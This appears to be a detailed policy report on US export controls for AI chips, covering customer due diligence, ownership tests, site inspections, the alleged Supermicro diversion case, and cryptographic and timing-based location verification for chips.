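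Before November 2026, a server maker selling to a Malaysian data centre mainly checked the data centre itself. It now has to find out about the data centre's customers too, and The National Law Review describes this diligence as running "two layers deep". To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, the server maker must hold information about the data centre's customer checks that it can give to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. A signed promise to obey US law would probably not be enough, because it would not show how the data centre checks its customers.

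Law firms have suggested what to ask. A questionnaire that combined their advice would cover:

- the legal name, headquarters and ultimate parent of each customer that rents controlled chips;
- the shareholders at every level above the customer, and who appoints its directors;
- how much computing power each customer group can use, added up across linked sites;
- what the customer will run, and whether it is working for itself or for a client;
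- whether the customer may resell its capacity, and to whom;
- who pays the bills.

According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), a customer's name, a delivery address and an end-use certificate may no longer be enough. Katten recommends that operators also write leases that ban resale, ban use by companies from restricted countries, and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Without those rights, an operator that discovers a Chinese client might have to choose between breaking its contract and breaking US law.

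The supplier should keep the operator's answers, the documents behind them and a note of how it resolved each doubt. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) gives five years as the minimum time to keep export records. A supplier that relies on the exemption for recommender systems must also file a report with BIS that lists the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made.

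A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about later changes of use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must also make clear that whoever uses or transfers the chips for a prohibited rental has to obtain the licence. The supplier would be wise to get a signed acknowledgement. A reseller must give its own notice to the next buyer.

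Law firms differ on how long the supplier's duty lasts. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a continuing obligation to monitor, while Morrison Foerster assesses the supplier's knowledge at the time of the transaction. The second reading fits the licence requirement better, because the party that changes the use of the chips must apply for the licence. But anything a supplier learns after delivery will count as knowledge when the same data centre orders more servers.

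### Why a refusal counts as knowledge

When a data centre cannot or will not explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This presumption builds on the EAR's broad definition of knowledge, under which a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS has long told exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them.

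A supplier that meets a refusal can resolve the doubt with other evidence, apply for a licence or abandon the sale. If it ships anyway, it will have to show that it resolved the doubt, and BIS will not have to prove what the supplier's staff suspected. It is unclear whether BIS could penalise a supplier that ignored a refusal if the data centre turned out to have no Chinese customers.

Treating operators that cannot answer like those that refuse is harsh on some honest ones. A co-location operator may know its tenant but none of the tenant's customers, and a cloud provider may have promised its customers confidentiality. The supplier can ask the co-location tenant instead, and a cloud provider can ask its customers to consent to disclosure when they sign or renew. BIS can justify treating inability and refusal alike because an operator trying to hide a Chinese customer would give the same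 excuses.

The presumption does not apply when an operator gives a complete but false answer. A supplier would lack knowledge if it reasonably believed the answer, unless other warning signs should have made it doubtful.

### Red flags and the evidence that resolves them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists red flags for chip sales. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that the list is illustrative and adds to the general know-your-customer guidance already in the EAR. The table combines the main warning signs from both with those in the new rule. Sellers have to judge what evidence is enough, so the last column contains suggestions.

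| Red flag | What it may indicate | Evidence that would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or its orders rose sharply afterwards | Someone set it up, or is using it, to get around the controls | Audited accounts, the source of its funds, and contracts with its own customers |
| The data centre cannot show that it has enough power, cooling and space | The servers will go somewhere else | An electricity contract, engineering plans and a site visit |
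| The buyer will not identify its owners or headquarters | It has a Chinese parent | Share registers at each level, up to named people |
| A cloud provider cannot say who its large users are | Restricted-country companies are renting the chips | A list of large users with their ultimate parents, and the records of the provider's checks |
| The money comes from a company with no apparent part in the sale | The real buyer is hidden | A contract that explains the payer's role, and the payer's own ownership records |
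| The delivery address is a freight company, or the buyer declines installation and maintenance | The buyer plans to ship the servers on | Delivery to a named data centre, and installation records with serial numbers |
| The customer shares an address with a company on the Entity List | It is a front for that company | Proof of separate owners, managers and premises |

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. An AI start-up founded since 2022 has no earlier history of buying chips, so the founding date matters mainly when the order is also large for the company's size. Evidence from an independent source is more reliable than a document from the customer, since prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case falsified the paperwork that compliance staff relied on.

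In its 2025 guidance, BIS directed suppliers to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. That benchmark is now out of date, because about 1 megawatt of H100 servers is enough to exceed the rental limit. A supplier that kept the 10-megawatt cut-off would miss sites that could exceed the limit several times over.

### Headquarters, ownership and control

US rules use three tests to connect a customer with a Chinese company, and a customer can pass one and fail another.

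| Test | Question | Where it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Does the company, or its ultimate parent, have its headquarters in a restricted country? | Licences for controlled chips, including the limit on remote access | In force |
| Ownership | Do companies on certain US lists together own 50% or more of it? | The Affiliates Rule, which covers all kinds of exports | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
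| Control | Can someone in a restricted country direct it, whatever the shareholdings? | The customer checks that the remote-access rule requires | In force, as something to find out |

The headquarters test sets no ownership threshold, and neither the customer's location nor its place of registration settles the result. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that a licence is necessary even if the recipient is in a third country such as Singapore, according to National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou.

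Control is the least certain of the three. The licence requirement mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents, while the accompanying note on customer checks also mentions control. Jones Day summarises the licence requirement itself as covering companies that people in China own or control. Holland & Knight more cautiously writes that the note "appears" to include control in the meaning of "ultimate parent". Until BIS clarifies this, a supplier that finds Chinese control without a Chinese parent should ask BIS before shipping.

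### The Affiliates Rule

Entity List restrictions on a parent company have traditionally not applied to its legally distinct subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, would automatically extend those restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. The rule excludes companies in the United States, so it would not cover Aivres even if Inspur owned all of it.

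BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent linked the latest extension to talks on a wider trade deal, so another extension is possible.

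While the suspension lasts, listing a company does not automatically restrict its subsidiaries. For example, the November listing of Megaspeed does not cover subsidiaries that BIS did not name. Using a subsidiary as a front for a listed parent would probably still be illegal.

Crowell & Moring also advises that "Red Flag 29" of the Affiliates Rule remains in force. This red flag would require an exporter that knows a listed company has a stake in its customer to find out how large the stake is, or to obtain a licence if it cannot. The advice is hard to reconcile with BIS's original suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), which suspended all the changes the Affiliates Rule had made to the EAR. Whether Red Flag 29 is in force matters little for controlled chips, because the remote-access rule separately requires suppliers to ask about ownership.

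### Tracing one ownership chain

Suppose a Singaporean company wants to rent 500 B200s (18 million TPP) at a data centre in Osaka. Its founders in Singapore own 40%, and a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the other 60%. A company in Shenzhen owns 55% of the holding company, and foreign investors own the rest.

The Shenzhen company owns a majority of the holding company, which owns a majority of the tenant, so the tenant's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The data centre's suppliers would therefore need a licence. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shenzhen company only a 33% interest in the tenant (60% × 55%), but that is the wrong calculation for export controls.

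Kharon explains that the Affiliates Rule calculation also "resets" at each level of ownership, so BIS treats a company that reaches 50% restricted ownership as fully restricted when assessing what that company owns. The next table shows what happens if the holding company's owners change, assuming that the Chinese shareholders are on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule is in force.

| Owners of the holding company | Headquarters test | Ownership test | Control |
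|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen company 55%, foreign investors 45% | Restricted | Restricted, because 55% and then 60% both reach the threshold | Chinese |
| Shenzhen company 45% and most of the board seats, many small investors 55% | Unclear | Not restricted | Chinese |
| Shenzhen company 30%, another listed Chinese company 20%, foreign investors 50% | Unclear, as there is no obvious single parent | Restricted, because 30% and 20% add up to 50% | Depends on whether the two act together |

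The Shenzhen company could move from the first row to the second by selling 10% of the holding company to friendly investors, and still choose the directors. According to The National Law Review, BIS included ownership and control in the customer checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Tracing the chain requires documents at each level. Singapore's company register would show the holding company as a shareholder, but the British Virgin Islands does not routinely publish shareholders' names, so the operator would have to ask the tenant for a certified share register and a list of the holding company's directors. If the tenant refused, the operator could not answer its supplier's questions, and the presumption of knowledge would apply. The operator should repeat the check when the lease comes up for renewal or the tenant asks for more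 chips, because a share sale can change the owner within days.

### How intermediaries defeat the check

INF Tech, the Shanghai company, rented directly from Indosat in Jakarta, with no such chain between them. If Aivres sold the racks to Indosat now, it would have to ask who would use them, and an honest answer would mean that Aivres needed a licence.

The weak point in that check is Aivres, which would have to ask the questions and is part-owned by Inspur, a company on the Entity List. Such a supplier has little reason to press for an unwelcome answer, which is one argument for BIS reviewing sales to Indonesia before they happen, as it now does.

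The deal would have been much harder to detect if Indosat had rented the racks to an Indonesian reseller, which then sub-let them to INF Tech. Indosat could have said truthfully that none of its customers had Chinese owners. The rule would still cover the rental because it counts indirect access, but a supplier that checked only the data centre's direct customers would miss INF Tech. The operator's contract should therefore require resellers to name their clients and hold those clients to the same requirement.

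A Chinese group could lend money to a Singaporean founder who owns all the shares in a new company. The company register would show no Chinese owner, although the loan agreement might give the lender control. The operator should ask where the money came from and compare the amount with the size of the order. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 334 B200s for a year costs about $8.8 million, and a three-month-old company should be able to explain how it will pay.

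Ownership checks don't reveal that a customer is training a model for someone else, as the Singaporean company does in the Johor example. If all its shareholders were Singaporean, it could answer every question about them truthfully. An operator can learn more by asking who specified the model, who supplied the data, who is paying for the training and who will receive the weights. Katten recommends obtaining written statements about use, including model training. A customer could lie, but the lie would give the operator grounds to end the lease and give investigators a false statement to prove.

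The Singaporean company would also risk being added to the Entity List itself. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, BIS warned in May 2025 that it might list foreign parties for training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in arms-embargoed countries, even if those parties had not broken the EAR.

### Nvidia's 51% condition

In November 2026, the Financial Times first reported Nvidia's condition that operators do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. Nvidia had introduced it during the summer, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Sales staff and regional managers passed it on verbally. It applies worldwide but only to new contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor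 denied the report when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

It is unclear what the 51% measures. Tom's Hardware describes it as a share of services and TechRadar mainly as a share of revenue. Either way, it covers the operator's whole business, while the US controls concern computing power at a data centre or a group of linked ones. BIS also reads the 2023 control as depending on whether one company from a restricted country is the main user, whereas Nvidia apparently counts all Chinese customers together. The examples below show how far the results of the two tests can differ.

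| Operator | Nvidia's condition | US controls on remote users |
|---|---|---|
| Five unlinked sites with 1,000 B200s each, one of them rented entirely to a Chinese company | Met, with a Chinese share of about 20% | Licence needed, because the company has 36 million TPP and is the site's main user |
| One site with 400 B200s, of which two unrelated Chinese companies rent 160 each | Not met, with a Chinese share of 80% | Probably no licence, because the total is 11.5 million TPP and neither company has more than half |
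| A phone company that rents 2,304 B200s to a Shanghai start-up and has millions of local subscribers | Possibly met, if all revenue counts | Licence needed, because the start-up has 83 million TPP |

The last example is close to Indosat's position, so Nvidia's condition might not have stopped the INF Tech deal even if it had been in place then. The headquarters test also counts a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese, but it is unclear whether Nvidia would.

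Still, the condition has some value. Nvidia can enforce it by withholding chips, without proving a breach of export law, and operators must start recording how much of their business is Chinese. A Singapore-based cloud provider told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". The condition also affects Nvidia's legal position. If an operator reports that 40% of its business is Chinese, Nvidia has a reason to ask how many chips that represents and could not easily claim ignorance later.

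## Count the chips on site

Ownership checks cannot show whether a data centre still holds the chips it bought, so someone has to inspect the site. BIS calls this an end-use check. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, describes it as an on-site verification of whether a party to a deal is a reliable recipient of American goods. BIS can visit before it decides on a licence or after the goods arrive. At the 625-server site in Johor described earlier, a visit before the licence decision would cover the building and its power supply, and a visit after delivery would cover the servers.

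### Getting access

The EAR provide for site visits, but US officials cannot enter a building in Malaysia unless the host government agrees and the operator cooperates. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), BIS analysts choose the sites and notify the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer or a visiting team then arranges a date with the US embassy's help.

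BIS can act against operators that refuse inspections. If a licence requires the operator to admit inspectors, turning them away is a breach. American-owned operators in the five listed countries need no licence, so they have no such condition to breach, although BIS can subpoena an American parent's records. BIS can also put a company it cannot check on its Unverified List. Suppliers then cannot use licence exceptions for that company, and they need its signed promise to cooperate with checks before shipping it goods that require no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) includes a procedure for getting off the list.

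Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, it starts the process of listing a company as unverified if the host government blocks a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List. A dishonest operator could use those four months to remove the evidence. BIS would do better to have both the operator and the host government agree, before the chips ship, to allow checks within a day or two of a request.

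### The records to bring

The officer needs records from the exporter, because a dishonest operator can fake its own. BIS analysts try to obtain the licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and a description of the product. At a data centre the officer also needs the serial number of every server and chip. Server builders keep these numbers, and Gigabyte used them to trace the rack in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer.

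BIS does not require its analysts to get these documents. The inspector general's auditors reviewed 157 checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that 111 files lacked shipping records or other evidence. Analysts later produced documents for 79 of them but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. Those checks did not concern AI chips, but an officer who arrives in Johor without serial numbers can count the boxes but cannot confirm that they hold the chips that were shipped.

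### On the data centre floor

The officer should pick servers at random from the exporter's list and ask to see each one. Picking only from the racks would miss any server that is no longer there. Picking a few from the racks and looking for them on the list is still worthwhile, because this can reveal servers that the operator has borrowed for the visit.

The serial number sticker on the outside of a server is weak evidence because anyone can move it. The server's management software reports the serial numbers of the server and its chips, which the officer can compare with the exporter's list. An operator could fake what appears on its screens, so the officer should start some servers from a drive that BIS has prepared and run a short calculation. A dummy server will not start, and a weaker chip will take too long to finish the calculation.

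Opening a server mainly confirms that something occupies each chip position, because the eight chips in a typical server sit under large heat sinks. Opening or restarting a server also interrupts a customer's work, so an officer might do it for a handful and rely on software for the rest. Officers also need to open sealed crates, like the ones BIS officials found at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia.

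The officer should interview staff separately and ask who installed the servers, when they arrived and who repairs them. Repair records are useful because an outsider can confirm them. Nvidia says it gives diverted systems no service or support, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. A large site with no repairs after a year would be suspicious.

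### The possible findings

The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The table gives the results of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

| Rating | What it means | Checks | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The user is complying with the licence and the rules | 544 | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of diversion, unauthorised use or another breach | 38 | BIS adds the parties to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead |
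| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the user refused access or could not account for the goods | 94 | BIS adds the parties to the watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List |

A check on the Johor operator that sold 50 servers would be rated unfavourable if there were evidence of the sale, but might only be rated unverified if the operator could not explain the missing servers. A guilty operator therefore has a reason to stay silent, unless BIS treats unexplained gaps as seriously as proven sales.

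BIS did not always follow up on its checks. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, seven of the 38 unfavourable checks produced no investigative lead, and BIS never added the parties in 15 of the 94 unverified checks to the watch list. It added another party nearly two years late. BIS accepted four of the inspector general's six recommendations for improving the process.

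### How many servers to check

If 10% of a site's servers are missing, a server picked at random from the exporter's list has a 90% chance of being there. The chance that 29 such servers are all there is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so checking 29 finds at least one missing server about 95% of the time. The sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a missing server is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the share missing.

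| Share of servers missing | Chance that checking 29 finds a gap | Servers to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 25% | 299 |

At an assumed ten minutes per server, checking 29 servers takes about five hours and checking 299 takes about 50 hours. The formula assumes a very large site, so it overstates the number of checks needed at smaller ones. Of Johor's 625 servers, the officer would need to check 245 to detect that six were missing, or 35 to detect that 50 were missing.

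If 62 servers worth about $17 million in total were missing from the 625, a sample of 29 would still find no gap nearly 5% of the time. A gap does not prove diversion, because a server may be away for repair.

The calculation also assumes that the exporter's list is complete, that the officer picks servers at random, that nobody moves servers during the visit, and that the officer can tell when a server is missing. The last of these is the weakest. If the operator has replaced the missing 10% with dummies and the officer recognises only half of them, the sample needed rises from 29 to 59. If the officer recognises none, the officer will find nothing even after checking every server.

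### When a correct count misleads

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that there were thousands of dummy servers at sites used by Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case. The number of boxes could therefore have matched the records.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, recounts that Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in Taiwan, allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data centre space.

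During one audit, an auditor was allegedly away at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the outside broker, supplied photos and videos of the dummies (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Prosecutors also say Sun lied to the Commerce Department officer who inspected the dummies in December 2025.

An auditor could have exposed the scheme with a rough calculation, without counting the chips. $2.5 billion buys about 9,300 eight-chip servers at $270,000 each, and they would draw about 94 megawatts at full load. Some could have been waiting for installation, but Company-1 would have needed data centres with about that much power to use them all. The auditor could have visited the buildings listed in the leases and asked for their electricity bills.

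An accurate count can also be out of date a week later. BIS officers check less than 1% of exported items each year, so an operator that has just passed a check may reasonably expect not to see them again soon. A count cannot detect a rental like INF Tech's in Jakarta either, because the servers never move.

### Responses and status of the case

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, which cover breaking export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), so prosecutors still have to prove their case against both. The court moved Liaw's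 trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

In a March letter, Supermicro's chief executive described the company as a victim of schemes that deceived federal authorities and its own compliance team (Supermicro, 2026). In August, Supermicro (2026) announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that any current member of senior management knew of the alleged scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who has left. The company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies and adopted all the directors' recommendations on export compliance.

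In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including two from Supermicro and one from Nvidia, over exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, which replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

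### Who should do the counting

The costs below are rough estimates that assume an inspector costs $200,000 a year, including overheads but not travel.

| Who counts | Cost | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government officers | About $8,000 for two people for a week | Needs the host government's consent and the operator's cooperation | No interest in the sale, but they may depend on the operator for information |
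| The supplier's auditors | Similar, and the supplier pays | Through the sales contract, usually without host-government involvement | Weak, because the supplier wants the next order |
| Independent auditors | Higher, because the firm adds its profit | Through the contract or a licence condition | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Permanent monitors | About $1 million a year for one post around the clock | Continuous, if the licence and the host government allow it | Good at first, but monitors can grow close to the staff |

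Supplier audits are the easiest to arrange, and suppliers can enforce them by withholding the next shipment. Their main weakness, as the alleged Supermicro scheme shows, is that people who profit from a sale may be able to influence the audit. Compliance staff should therefore be able to block a shipment without the sales department overruling them, and at least two auditors should attend each visit.

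Outside auditors are not enough on their own. A 2024 investigation led by a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had evaded export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut noted that the alleged scheme was under way at the time. If a tenth of the company's transactions had been corrupt, even reviewers who could recognise every corrupt one would have had a 31% chance of finding none in a random sample of 11. BIS could make audits more independent by choosing the auditor, charging the operator for the work and sending its own officers to repeat some of the counts.

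Permanently staffing one monitoring post day and night takes about five people and would cost $1 million a year, about 0.6% of the price of the servers in Johor. That cost is modest for a large site but hard to justify for one with 50 servers. BIS could start with the three large Johor sites that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency makes unannounced visits to some uranium enrichment plants.

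### Unannounced visits

BIS usually gives notice before a visit, so a dishonest operator has time to borrow servers from another site or relabel dummy servers. A surprise visit would make this harder, but BIS would need the host government to agree in advance, and the operator could still delay officers at the gate. An officer should therefore ask for security camera recordings from the days before the visit, like those that prosecutors cite in the Supermicro case.

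Surprise visits also discourage operators from selling servers after a check. An operator that expects its next visit in a year has twelve months to sell servers without risking a check. If visits come at random, averaging one a year, it faces a 22% chance of another within three months. But surprise visits do little to expose dummy servers that stay in place permanently. Some of the dummies from Supermicro's August 2025 audit were allegedly still available for the Commerce Department's check in December.

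### Cryptographic proof of identity

Nvidia's data centre chips since the H100 each contain a private key, a secret number that the chip can use to sign a message without revealing it. Nvidia issues a matching certificate. An officer's laptop would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it, and the laptop would check the signature against the certificate. A dummy chip with a genuine sticker could not produce the signature, and a recorded answer would fail because the random number is new each time.

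This would also remove most of the need for sampling, because a script could query all 5,000 chips in Johor while they were running. The supplier would have to give BIS a list of the chips it sent there. The operator would have to let the officer's software reach servers that customers were using, which some customers would resist.

A smuggler could defeat this method by connecting a dummy to the internet and passing the officer's number to the real chip in Shanghai, which would sign it correctly. The officer can prevent this by disconnecting some servers from the network and testing their chips directly. Servers in a warehouse need power before their chips can sign a number, so the officer should choose some at random and require the operator to start them at a data centre.

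## Locate chips without visiting them

A smuggler can fool an officer in Johor by relaying the officer's random number to a chip in Shanghai. The officer can detect the relay by timing the reply, because a signal in optical fibre needs at least 38 milliseconds to reach Shanghai and return. A trusted server nearby could take the same measurement over the internet, without an officer on site. Engineers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. It can show that a chip is not in China, but not who is using it.

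### How timing sets a maximum distance

The check adds a clock to the signed reply that an officer's laptop would request:

1. A "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts the clock.
2. The chip returns the number signed with its private key, and the server stops the clock.
3. The server checks the signature and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

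Signals in fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. The message travels both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance. A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 km away. The table shows the shortest possible round-trip times from a landmark in Johor, using straight-line distances.

| Where the chip is | Distance | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip at the speed of light |
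|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 25 km | 0.25 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Jakarta | 920 km | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| Southern Hainan, the nearest part of China | 1,960 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 38 ms | 25 ms |

The Hainan row ignores the disputed islands in the South China Sea. The last column matters because microwave links carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than ordinary fibre. A cautious regulator would therefore treat a 4-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 600 km. Even at that speed, a reply in under 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan and anywhere farther away.

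A slow reply proves much less, because cables take indirect routes, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. A 30-millisecond reply might come from Shenzhen or from a busy network in Johor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper, lists routing and congestion among the main difficulties and suggests checking results against internet providers' network data. Since these problems only add delay, the server should repeat the check many times and use the fastest reply.

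Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could use a private fibre line to make a chip seem closer than it is to a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds. If the system assumed that messages usually take twice the minimum time, it would place a chip in Shenzhen with a direct line to Johor only about 1,300 km from Johor, and therefore outside China. A system that calculates only the maximum possible distance would avoid this mistake but would be less precise.

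That distinction goes back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It separated locating a chip from the easier problem of showing that the chip is not in a restricted country, and suggested solving the easier problem as soon as possible. CNAS took up the idea in 2025, adding that the results would help identify which exporters had handled smuggled chips.

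### What the method needs

Landmarks have to be close to the chips, especially near China's borders. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from Chinese territory, so a landmark there could confirm that a chip in the city is outside China only if the reply arrived within about 1.4 milliseconds, or 0.9 on the cautious assumption. The chip would have to sign its reply almost instantly. A reply from a chip in Johor could take at least 13 milliseconds. The server could subtract the time a chip needs to sign, provided that owners cannot speed up the signing.

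The key must never leave the chip. If a smuggler copied it, an ordinary computer in Johor could answer for a chip in Shanghai, and the response times would wrongly place the chip in Johor. The owner might also reinstall old firmware, the chip's built-in software, to remove the location feature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's protection against such rollbacks is probably too weak and that new chips could be necessary. A fingerprint based on small physical differences between chips could replace the stored key, an idea *5G CATS* (2026) attributes to Tee and Happel.

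The landmarks need protection too, because whoever controls one can falsify its measurements. BIS should run some of them itself, or at least audit them, because a chip maker that ran the whole network would be checking sales it profits from.

### Chips that stop answering

The owner of a chip in Shanghai can keep it offline instead of faking its answer, so the useful result of regular checks is a list of chips that have stopped responding. At the Johor site that sold 50 of its 625 servers, 400 chips would stop responding. A daily check would reveal this the next day, whereas a half-yearly inventory might not reveal it for six months.

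Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only once an operator has installed and networked the chips, so it cannot locate them in transit or in a warehouse. The crated servers that officials found at Megaspeed's site would not have responded whether or not the company meant to use them. BIS would need to set a date by which every delivered chip must first respond. With a 60-day deadline and chips that support the method, the servers that allegedly went to China in April and May 2025 in the Supermicro case would have stood out by July, before the audit with the dummies.

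BIS can ask for more evidence before it sends an officer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking chips by serial number and requiring the operator to send them to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. At the Johor site, where 8% of the chips are missing, a sample of 36 chips picked at random would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. But a smuggler could fly a few chips back from Shenzhen within that deadline, so BIS should also require a courier that records where it collected them. A live video tour is cheaper, but AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor should give the staff unexpected instructions.

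Like physical counts, location checks cannot detect renting. That requires checks on accounts and workloads.

### Satellites, software and trackers

Other methods can fill some of the gaps, but each locates something slightly different.

| Method | What it locates | When it works | How to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A chip with a secure key | When the chip is running and online | Keep the chip offline, or copy its key |
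| Satellite positioning | A radio receiver | Where satellite signals reach it | Fake the signal, or separate the receiver from the chip |
| Fleet-management software | The chips that an operator enrols | While the operator keeps the software running | Leave chips out, or enter a false place |
| Shipment tracker | The box or server that carries it | In transit, until its battery runs out | Find it, or repack the server |

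Satellite positioning suits phones and laptops, but AI chips need timing-based location checks instead, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. GeoComply sells location technology, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the technical point is sound because today's AI chips have no satellite receiver and the signals are weak inside a building full of metal racks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists a built-in receiver as one option, alongside geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside a set area. Both would be hard to add to chips already in use.

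*5G CATS* proposes using mobile-network signals with an extra security chip, which could act against a device outside its authorised area without waiting for an inspector. This would also need new hardware.

Trackers can follow chips in transit, when timing does not work. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to reach China. Some were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The placement matters because the logistics firm in the Supermicro case allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, which would have left behind any tracker in the original packaging. Trackers are useful for investigating a suspicious buyer, but officials would need to hide and follow far too many of them to monitor every shipment.

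### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025 Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence tool as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool lets these companies confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

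A program on each server reads the chips' temperature, power use, errors and settings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects, and the program cannot change a server's settings. The program also collects signed evidence from each chip, which Nvidia checks daily to confirm that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. This check works on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The 5,000 H200s in the Johor example could therefore appear in the inventory, but the tool could not verify their identity.

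It is less clear how the tool establishes location. In May 2026, Nvidia described the tool as grouping servers by the site where the customer enrolled them, and did not mention timing. *5G CATS* notes that Nvidia's identity check does not show where a chip is. If the tool relied on that check and the customer's entry, an operator could list a chip in Shanghai as being in Johor. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a timing method, which would solve this problem. The method uses Nvidia's own servers and will reportedly start with Blackwell chips.

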